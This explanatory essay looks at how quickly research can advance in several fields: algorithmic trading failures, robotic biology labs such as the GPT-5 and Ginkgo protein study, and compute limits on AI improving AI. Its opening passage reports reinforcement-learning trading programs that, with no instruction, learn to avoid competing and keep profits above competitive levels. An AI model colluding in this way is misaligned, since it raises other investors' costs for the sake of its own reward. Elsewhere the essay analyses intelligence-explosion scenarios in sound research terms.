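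The simulated traders were reinforcement-learning programs rewarded for profit. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they kept their profits above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened.

When prices contained little noise, the programs learned a *price-trigger strategy*. Each traded cautiously until the price moved as though a rival had traded heavily, and then traded heavily itself, which made cheating unprofitable. Noise prevents this strategy because the programs can't tell a rival's large order from a random price movement. But noise can also lead to cautious trading, through a mistake the paper calls *over-pruning*. A program tries a large trade, loses money through bad luck and gives up on large trades, so it never learns that they would have been profitable on average. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade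 cautiously and profit from it.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because he argues that it means having a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says that the programs had no agreement, communication or intent. The objection could matter in court, where prosecutors often have to prove an agreement, but it doesn't reduce the simulated profits or other investors' trading costs.

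It is uncertain whether real traders would learn to avoid competing. The rules of the simulated market stay fixed, so a program can practice there for as long as it needs, while a real market may change before the program has finished learning. But a firm might train its program in a simulator first, so that it would already avoid competing when it started trading in a real market.

### Five seconds in 2010

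On 6 May 2010, an automated program rapidly sold 75,000 E-mini futures worth about $4.1 billion, according to a joint report by the two US market regulators. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. Prices collapsed within minutes in what became known as the Flash Crash, and the fall spread from futures to individual shares, some of which sold for a penny.

A safeguard at CME then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without it. But five seconds is a long time for trading programs, 500,000 times the ten microseconds that can decide a race between them.

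*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared that day's E-mini trades with those of the previous three days and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern did not change as prices fell. Their programs responded to each new price at great speed but did not adapt during the fall.

Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Trades at half the earlier price were not cancelled, so the sellers bore the loss.

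### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the cause in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In the preceding days, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders activated that code, which no longer had a working check for when an order was complete.

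Customers had placed 212 orders, and the eighth server kept sending new orders to fill them. This resulted in four million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares short.

Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in one account almost as soon as the market opened. The account combined trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. No automatic limit stopped the orders. An internal system had sent 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

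The staff had to look for the cause while trading continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The attempt failed within minutes, but in that time the system could make hundreds of thousands more trades.

Knight could not undo its effect on the market. Its orders had moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Other investors had traded at those prices, and some gained while others lost. According to the SEC, Knight had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk accidentally used data from a weekend drill in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

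## Laboratory biology

In a biology laboratory, an experiment takes as long as the molecules, cells or animals in it need to react. An AI can design the next test in minutes, but it can't make a cell grow faster.

Suppose a detergent company asks an AI to find an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, that removes gravy stains in cold water. The laboratory can make a little of each candidate in a few hours and test it on a scrap of cloth. Making enough for a washing machine takes days, because the laboratory has to grow yeast that produces the enzyme. Volunteers then wear the washed shirts for several weeks to see whether their skin reacts. Factory workers who breathe in the powder might become allergic only after years. The AI could finish hundreds of rounds of cloth tests before it learned whether the enzyme causes allergies in workers.

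### Laboratories that take orders by computer

In a *self-driving laboratory*, robots carry out experiments, and software reads the results and chooses what to test next. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (2025) defines a *cloud laboratory* as one that customers control remotely by sending detailed commands as computer code. If an AI writes the commands and learns from the results, the cloud laboratory is also self-driving.

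Technicians still do the tasks that are too hard or too rare to automate. The commercial operator Emerald Cloud Lab gives the example of a customer who processes 46,620 samples a year, compared with 8,880 in a traditional laboratory. But customers get poorer feedback, because they can't easily check how the laboratory handled a sample or why a test failed.

Ginkgo Bioworks runs a laboratory of this kind in Boston, with about 50 robotic carts. Each cart holds one instrument and a robotic arm, and a track carries samples between carts. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that Ginkgo opened the service to outside researchers in March 2026, with prices starting at $39 a run.

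Such laboratories are still rare. Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty estimated in an interview that people do 99% of science by hand at the bench (Buntz, 2026, *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments*). Laboratory robots have existed since the 1980s, but most repeat a single procedure. According to Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?*, changing the procedure often means re-engineering the system, while researchers may change what they do every day.

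### One round of the OpenAI and Ginkgo study

The largest published test of an AI in charge of biology experiments is described in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots and asked the model to make *cell-free protein synthesis* cheaper. In this technique, scientists break cells open, take out the machinery that builds proteins and mix it with DNA and other ingredients, so they don't have to wait for living cells to grow.

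Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American that it is hard to design good experiments and to verify that a design is good. The team therefore chose a test protein that makes verification easy, a harmless jellyfish protein that glows green. Measuring its brightness with an instrument shows how much of it a mixture has produced.

One round had four stages:

1. GPT-5 proposed mixtures for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, alongside reference samples.
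2. A program checked every design, for example to make sure that the ingredients were in stock and the volumes were allowed. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as it needed.
3. Robots filled the plates, stored them while the protein formed, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. People prepared and loaded the supplies.
4. GPT-5 read the data, wrote a notebook entry about what it thought the results meant and designed the next plates. This took about an hour.

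The program caught nearly all impossible designs. Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had a fundamental flaw. In one of them, GPT-5 had added so many ingredients that it specified a negative amount of water.

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford reported in 2025. The yield rose 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per liter. These costs cover only the ingredients. Smith and colleagues took the benchmark figures from the Stanford paper, so differences between the two laboratories may explain part of the improvement.

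### Two hundred tests a day, one round a month

In about six months, the project tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. It averaged about 200 mixtures a day but ran only one round a month. The six main rounds used 480 of the plates, and the others presumably include trial runs and repeats.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results and relied on its training |
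| 2 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, analysis software, the Stanford paper, more detailed data, better DNA and better cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | A scoring guide, written by experts, for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

Storing a plate for 20 hours and thinking for one hour take less than a day in total. Smith and colleagues don't publish a timetable for the rest of the month, but they describe much of the work. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often gave results that differed by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the ingredients by hand and changed several, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. Later they bought the ingredients GPT-5 had suggested, switched to a different DNA design and improved how they made the cell extract.

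According to the paper, eight people prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies, another eight made the cell extract and six more monitored the robots remotely. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' instructions. Some of the delay may have come from queues, since other scientists were using the same robots. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in storage for 30 hours instead of 20. The last three rounds took two months, so even after most of the repairs, a round took about three weeks.

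By Amdahl's law, faster thinking would barely have shortened the project. The model's thinking took one hour in a month, a fraction *f* of about 0.0014, so eliminating it would have finished the project about 0.1% sooner. If the people and robots had needed no time instead, thinking would have taken one hour in 21, or about 5%, the same share that Blekhman supposed for science in general.

Better thinking could still have reduced the number of rounds. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, doubts that intelligence explains the result, which he attributes to the model's ability to run experiments around the clock. By contrast, Andrew Beam of the start-up Lila Sciences calls major discoveries "intelligence-limited" in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. Each man's view favors his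 own business, since Kelly sells laboratories and Beam's company builds AI for scientific reasoning.

The plate counts only partly support Kelly. The first three rounds used half of the 480 plates without beating the benchmark. The fourth used a tenth of them and beat it on plates of the same kind, after GPT-5 got better information and materials. The number of tests alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

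### How much credit, and for how much

Several things changed at once before the fourth round, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* raises this problem and adds that the process was not purely autonomous, since people repaired the ingredients. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett considers the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own and finds it hard to know how much his published work helped.

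Shetty replies that GPT-5 suggested the most important saving, replacing one group of expensive ingredients with a cheaper one, before it saw Jewett's paper. That is good evidence that the model contributed its own ideas, though its training data may have included older work on the same subject. She agrees that people chose the problem and set the limits.

The project also improved production of only one protein. When the team used one of its best mixtures to make twelve others, a standard test detected six of them and a second test detected nine. Shetty told Buntz that "you get what you optimize for" and that other proteins would need more rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) likewise acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the result extends to other proteins or cell-free systems.

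Even for the green protein, the robots' plates were a proxy test. The 40% saving comes from tests that people did by hand in small tubes, where the mixtures get more oxygen and yield several times as much protein. Of the six finalists, the mixture that yielded the most on the plates came fifth in the tubes, and the one that yielded the least tied for first. The differences in the tubes were small compared with the measurement error, so the order could be partly chance. But GPT-5 couldn't have learned which mixture was best in a tube from the robots' plate results alone.

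### From hours to decades

Cell-free reactions are among the fastest tests in biology. Other tests depend on cells dividing, animals growing or a patient's disease running its course. The times below are rough, and individual studies can fall outside them.

| Test | What the experimenter waits for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-free mixture | A protein forms | 3 to 20 hours |
| Bacteria or yeast | Cells multiply | 1 to several days |
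| Human cells in a dish | Cells divide, about once a day, and respond | Days to weeks |
| Mice | Animals grow, fall ill or age | Weeks to 2 years |
| People | A disease improves, returns or appears | Months to decades |

Robots let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't make cells respond faster. Scientific American reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells. Ten rounds of a three-year trial, run one after another, would still take 30 years.

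Learning latency usually grows with test latency. Copies of a cell-free mixture are nearly identical, but patients differ in age, genes and habits, so a trial needs many of them, such as the 384 per group in Lehr's example. Doctors have to find these patients, and the last to join may start treatment long after the first.

Speeding up the early stages of drug development has a limited effect on the total time because of the long waits at the end. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2026), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite a company that says it took 18 months, instead of the usual five or six years, to go from the start of a project to a drug candidate ready for the last checks before human trials. If those checks, the trials and official approval took another seven years, the whole process would shrink from about 12.5 years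 to 8.5. The early work would be almost four times as fast, but patients would get the drug only about 1.5 times as fast.

### Which delays come from nature

Hebenstreit and colleagues distinguish biological limits, such as how fast cells grow or proteins fold, from delays that institutions create, such as waiting for deliveries, a free machine, approval or a journal's decision. In principle, people could remove the institutional delays without changing the experiment.

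*Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes a University of Wisconsin project in which four copies of an AI searched for enzymes that tolerate heat. Each copy chose three enzymes a round for 20 rounds. On the team's own robots, a round takes nine hours from the AI's request to the result, and the enzymes need only three of those hours to form. Twenty rounds without a break would take 7.5 days.

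The experiments ran in a commercial cloud laboratory, which split each round into five hours on one day and five on the next, so 20 rounds take at least 40 days. According to Hebenstreit and colleagues, the project took six months, including shipping delays. So more than 95% of the time was neither biology nor robot work. Better planning might have cut the project to two months.

Measurement noise also affected how many rounds the Wisconsin AI needed. All four copies started with the same six enzymes, but small errors led them to different first choices. One copy found highly heat-resistant enzymes by round 7, while another needed 17 rounds. At nine hours a round, the ten extra rounds took almost four days. In a field where each round takes a year, they would take ten years.

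Idle equipment is another organizational delay. Kelly says that instruments at a laboratory bench are in use less than 20% of the time, compared with about 70% in an automated laboratory. The 70% is his own estimate, and he sells automated laboratories, but the low figure for benches is plausible because most are probably empty at night. He also points out that research groups typically learn of each other's results only every year or two, when a paper comes out, whereas AI systems sharing a laboratory could exchange raw data daily.

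Chemistry and materials science have fewer biological limits, and some of the reported gains there are larger. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in eight days. At an estimated half a day per experiment, one person would have needed 344 days, or 43 times as long. Most of that gain comes from running samples in parallel, so it doesn't mean that each round was 43 times shorter. Another robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, only about 1.7 times as fast.

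The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new battery materials and other compounds, works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American. But it stops when a rack jams or a powder runs out. If that happens at night, a graduate student gets a message and tries to fix the problem remotely.

Checking the A-Lab's results took much longer than producing them. In 2023 its researchers announced that the robots had made dozens of new materials within days. Other scientists then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* later published a correction. Specialists can take months to confirm or reject an apparent success that a robot produces within hours. Human reviewers had similar trouble keeping up with AI-written code.

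Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a cloud laboratory company that claims to produce publication-quality data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. By the company's own figures, the average time to publication fell only from about two years to one, because much of that time is spent outside the experiment.

Some organizational delays serve a purpose. An ethics committee that takes two months to review a trial slows the research, but it also protects participants. A faster committee would be useful only if it still caught dangerous proposals. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe ethical approval as currently the most human-centered stage of biomedical research, though AI has begun to help with the paperwork.

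Some waits that look like physical limits can be shortened by changing the method. The same review describes a materials laboratory that cut a heating step from between two and six hours to ten minutes. In biology, cell-free synthesis removes the wait for cells to grow. But the new method may not give the same result. When the Wisconsin team made its best enzymes in living bacteria and tested them by hand, the enzymes were still much more heat-resistant than the natural ones, but by less than the robots had measured.

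Building the laboratories takes time too. *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), argues that experiments have to keep pace with AI. The 97-robot laboratory that Ginkgo is building at PNNL is planned to start work by 2030.

### What prediction can replace

Predictions can replace some slow laboratory experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding the shape in a laboratory often took months or years, and for many purposes the prediction is now good enough.

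AlphaFold could learn this because scientists had already measured many thousands of shapes. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley, told Scientific American that the system worked because of a large, highly curated dataset, and that researchers should create similar ones for human disease. Most biological questions have no comparable dataset. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that published papers often leave out failed experiments and important details, and that predicting how a cell will behave requires data on how it responds to many changes.

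Even when predictions can't replace tests, they can reduce the number needed. The Wisconsin AI could choose from 1,352 enzymes and found some of the best after testing less than 2% of them. Its predictions were still poor overall at that point, with a correlation of only about 0.5 with the team's best later estimate, but it only needed to be right about the few enzymes near the top. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* (2026) describes a system that needed just three autonomous rounds to find an enzyme for reading DNA that made 37% fewer errors than a commercial one.

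Both systems worked on enzymes, where tests are quick and success is measured by a single number. *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries* (2026) lists enzyme work among the narrow tasks at which autonomous laboratories have succeeded, and describes engineering whole cells as the next step. A cell contains thousands of different proteins that affect one another, so improving one enzyme can harm the cell in ways that testing the enzyme alone wouldn't reveal.

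Protein designers use prediction in much the same way. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design* (2026), a review of AI-designed proteins that attach to a chosen target, treats prediction as one part of a cycle of designing, making and testing. Good prediction can increase the demand for experiments, because faster design puts laboratories under pressure to test weekly or daily instead of monthly, a pace that requires robots.

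*Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* (2026) found that most of the AI systems for science it examined work only on computers and neither choose nor run experiments. It concludes that progress will depend less on generating more ideas than on standard connections to laboratories and better choices of what to test. AI can already greatly speed up research that needs no new experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a system that completed such projects, from reading the literature to analyzing existing data, in about eight hours instead of seven to 14 weeks.

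Prediction has made the least difference in experiments on animals and people, which are the slowest. Ringeisen complains that his field fails 90% of the time, and he thinks the remedy is either to run far more experiments or to build a better model of the disease. A computer model trained only on cells in a dish is limited by how well those cells represent the disease. It may predict the cells' behavior perfectly and still be wrong about a patient, who also has a liver and an immune system and may forget to take pills.

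Shetty doubts that biologists will ever be able to do without laboratory experiments. Ginkgo's business depends on her being right, but the data gaps that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe support her view for the near future. Their estimates assume that today's research methods stay in use, because they consider it too hard to predict how far simulation will replace experiments. If simulation replaced many experiments, biology could speed up more than they expect. Forecasts such as Dario Amodei's, that AI could dramatically accelerate biological discovery, depend partly on that possibility.

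### Spoiled plates and visible orders

After a failed cell-free test, the laboratory can easily throw away the plate and start again, but it can't recover the ingredients. Smith and colleagues say that supplies, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of an autonomous laboratory's experiments. Each extra plate an AI uses therefore adds to the cost, unlike an extra copy of a computer program, which costs almost nothing.

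Tests on living things are harder to reverse. Doctors can stop giving a volunteer a drug but may not be able to repair the harm it has done. Ginkgo also works on microbes for fertilizer. Once a farmer spreads living microbes on a field, they can multiply, and nobody can be sure of removing them all.

Laboratory work is also more visible to outsiders than a computation on a private machine. By the time the public heard about the GPT-5 project in February 2026, after six months of experiments, Ginkgo had bought ingredients from several suppliers and ordered DNA in bulk from another company. A cloud laboratory receives every experiment as a written order, so its operator has a chance to refuse it. Both the operator and the DNA supplier can also screen their customers.

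Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, worries about the same convenience. In Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026), he warns that AI could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments with questionable goals. He says the difficulty of the work has kept most of them out until now.

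## Research on AI itself

In AI research, a successful experiment can improve the experimenter, because developers use what they learn to train more capable models, which then help find still better training methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *core feedback loop*. Finding a better varnish, by contrast, doesn't make an AI better at finding the next one. AI research affects the speed of a takeoff more directly than any of the other five fields.

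If the loop became strong enough, progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of computer chips and human researchers, which is called a *software intelligence explosion*. The AI wouldn't have to wait for cells to grow or voters to answer questions, but it would still have to train models to test its ideas. Training takes computing power, or *compute*, and the AI would have no more of it than before.

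### From minutes to months

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as solving problems and writing code.

Suppose a researcher thinks that removing duplicate pages from a model's training text will improve the model. To be certain, she would have to train two full-size models, one with the duplicates and one without. *gw's Shortform*, a forum thread (gw, 2026), reports outside estimates that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. Hardly anyone could spend that long on a single idea, so she first tries it on a very small model, which may take only minutes to train. Programmers compete to train a small model as quickly as possible in a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. METR's *Notes*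 include a study of how much people and AI agents have each contributed to the contest's records.

Compute limits how many tests can run at once. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, in 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of the models it released. At that ratio, the compute for experiments would be enough for nine repeats of the final training runs, 900 tests that each use a hundredth as much compute, or 9,000 that each use a thousandth.

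A researcher can easily undo a failed test by deleting the model and going back to an earlier copy, but can't recover the compute.

The result is also easy to read. The usual score is the *loss*, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If *p* is always 25%, the loss is 1.39. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the loss. In this case it is 4, meaning that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Loss is a continuous score that a computer can calculate quickly, so it fits most of Wei's conditions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after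 pretraining.

But pretraining loss is only a proxy for capability, and it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

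### When a small model misleads

A quick test is useful only if its result also holds for a large model. The research group Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs a tenth as much compute is a tenfold gain. For some methods, that gain depends on the size of the test.

The best-known case is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the change reduced the compute needed by a factor of six in training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 28 at 10¹⁷ operations. At the scale on which the Transformer first appeared in 2017, the extrapolated gain is about 91-fold. A team that had tested it only at the smallest size would have underestimated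 the gain at the 2017 scale by a factor of 15. The opposite mistake is more expensive, because a company may not find out that an improvement disappears at scale until it has paid for a large run.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett still concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically.

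Researchers have been able to meet a compute requirement that doubles each year because the world's supply of AI chips has grown faster, by about 3.3 times a year in an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In a software intelligence explosion, that supply would stay fixed. If the requirement rises with progress rather than with calendar time, an AI that made ten years of progress in one would need about a thousand times more compute for its largest experiments by the end of that year, so it would have to find another way to test its ideas.

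### Researchers and chips in one formula

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a formula called the *constant elasticity of substitution*, or CES:

*Y* = [*α K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

In AI research, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is the amount of research labor from people or AI systems. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. *ρ* (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are *complements* if *ρ* is negative, meaning that a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve, and *substitutes* if *ρ* is positive. Economists often report the elasticity *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*) instead, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

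Let *Y*, *K* and *L* all equal 1 today, and suppose that *L* grows without limit while *K* stays at 1. When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks to zero, which leaves

*Y* = *α*^(1/*ρ*)

With equal weights (*α* = ½), the highest possible speed is 2^(−1/*ρ*) times today's, no matter how many AI researchers there are. That is 2⁵ = 32 times for *ρ* = −0.2, but only twice for *ρ* = −1. The gap that Demirer and colleagues found between writing code and releasing it follows the same formula with *ρ* = −3, so unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

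The table shows how many times faster software would improve if research labor grew and compute did not.

| *ρ* | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

The rows are fairly close together at ten times the labor, so we would learn little about where the ceiling is from the early effects of adding AI researchers.

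Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates of *ρ* for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, corresponding to ceilings between about 2 and 100. The estimate for US manufacturing is about −0.4. Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that complementarity that strong would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold.

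Even a low ceiling could allow a lot of progress. At six times today's speed, six years of progress would take one year. But progress would slow if each new idea took more experiments to find than the last, and most evidence from other industries suggests that ideas do get harder to find.

### Two models with opposite answers

Factories are a poor guide to AI laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data from AI companies. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

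Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that needs both should change the mix only a little. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted

ln(*K*/*L*) = constant + *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*)

where *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. They found *σ* = 2.58, so each 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. If this is right, compute and labor are substitutes, and a shortage of chips would put no ceiling on progress.

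However, researchers may have to test their ideas on models almost as large as the biggest ones, in which case their progress depends on how many of those tests they can run, not on how much compute they have. If chips become ten times cheaper while the largest model grows to need a hundred times more compute, a test at that size costs ten times more than before. Whitfill and Wu's other model uses the number of these near-frontier experiments in place of compute, and its estimate of *σ* is −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, hiring more researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

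The difference is too large to be statistical noise, so the answer depends on whether AI research needs near-frontier experiments, and the data can't show whether it does. No company published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second model is mainly about that number. The estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training implies a very different ratio, though the two figures may define training differently. The headcounts also include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu advise caution, and the paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and others calls their findings inconclusive.

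Whitfill and Wu also worked out what an explosion would require. If compute and labor are complements, progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. If compute and labor are substitutes, an explosion is possible even though ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder too quickly.

### Ways around a shortage of chips

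Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks a software intelligence explosion could get a long way before compute held it back. One of its arguments is that better methods would let researchers run more of the experiments they need on the same chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many such models. Each success would therefore allow more experiments in the next round.

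Abundant AI labor could also get more out of each experiment. AI researchers could design tests more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and speed up all the software involved. They could also test ideas on smaller models, even ones a thousandth of the size, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, need few large experiments.

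Forethought also objects to applying the economists' estimates to AI. Those estimates typically come from situations where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research labor by thousands or millions. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster the field would move if everyone in it were as good as the best person instead of the typical one. Their median guess was a factor of six. Studies over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize around whatever is plentiful. A manufacturer may need years to do that, but fast AI systems might do it in weeks.

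A skeptic can reply that better algorithms allow more experiments only on models of the same ability. The largest models use better algorithms too, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't rise. Forethought answers that researchers may be able to learn enough from ever smaller tests, and that progress should already have slowed if near-frontier experiments were essential. By one estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, training runs have grown by a factor of four or five a year since 2010. With chip growth of 3.3 times a year, this means the number of full-size runs the world could carry out has fallen by roughly a fifth to a third annually, yet algorithms have kept improving.

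That is good evidence against the strictest version of the skeptics' argument, in which extra labor is useless. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion, because companies were hiring rapidly and buying more chips throughout the period, and researchers were getting better at using small models to predict how large ones would perform. Whether AI systems could improve such predictions enough is unknown, and small tests can miss a lot, as the Transformer shows.

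Forethought's best guess for *ρ* is between −0.2 and 0. It says that where *ρ* falls in this range hardly matters until research labor has grown by several orders of magnitude, but the table above suggests it would matter sooner. With a thousand times the labor, progress would be 10 times as fast if *ρ* is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion at 10% to 40%, counting only cases in which effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. It describes the analysis as a rough research note.

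### Is data the scarcer input?

Removing duplicate pages is a way to improve the data rather than the model, and this kind of work may have mattered more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a typical public training recipe and text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

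The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, roughly a millionth of what a frontier model takes, so methods whose benefits grow with scale may look weaker than they are. They also measured ability with ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and newer text collections may simply contain more material that resembles the test questions.

If progress comes mainly from data, data could become a bottleneck that neither chips nor AI researchers remove. The newer collections were better partly because people had gathered more of the web, and an AI can't gather text that nobody has written. They also improved because of better methods for extracting and filtering pages, and an AI can test a filter on small models as quickly as any other idea. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the possible bottlenecks and cite work on both sides. One of the papers argues that most algorithmic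 progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a data shortage would do less harm.

Whether an AI can run reinforcement learning experiments at machine speed probably depends on the subject, because it can generate its own math problems and programming tasks but not data on the long-term effects of a drug.

### What the economists added in autumn 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the dispute over *ρ* by asking how strong the feedback loop is now. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Historically, a one-point rise has required about 15% more software efficiency. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that 15% more effort eventually brings 15% more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes AI research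 at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, using companies' own reports of how much AI helps their engineers. At that strength, each gain leads to a further gain about 60% as large, and so on, until the effect dies out at a total of about two and a half times the original gain. At 15%, it would not die out. They say the return has been rising lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

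They also explain how progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose training consists of two equally expensive processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the cost of that process to nothing, the total cost of training would only halve. They expect the biggest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. An acceleration could also be narrow, with AI becoming far better at optimizing algorithms but not at most other work.

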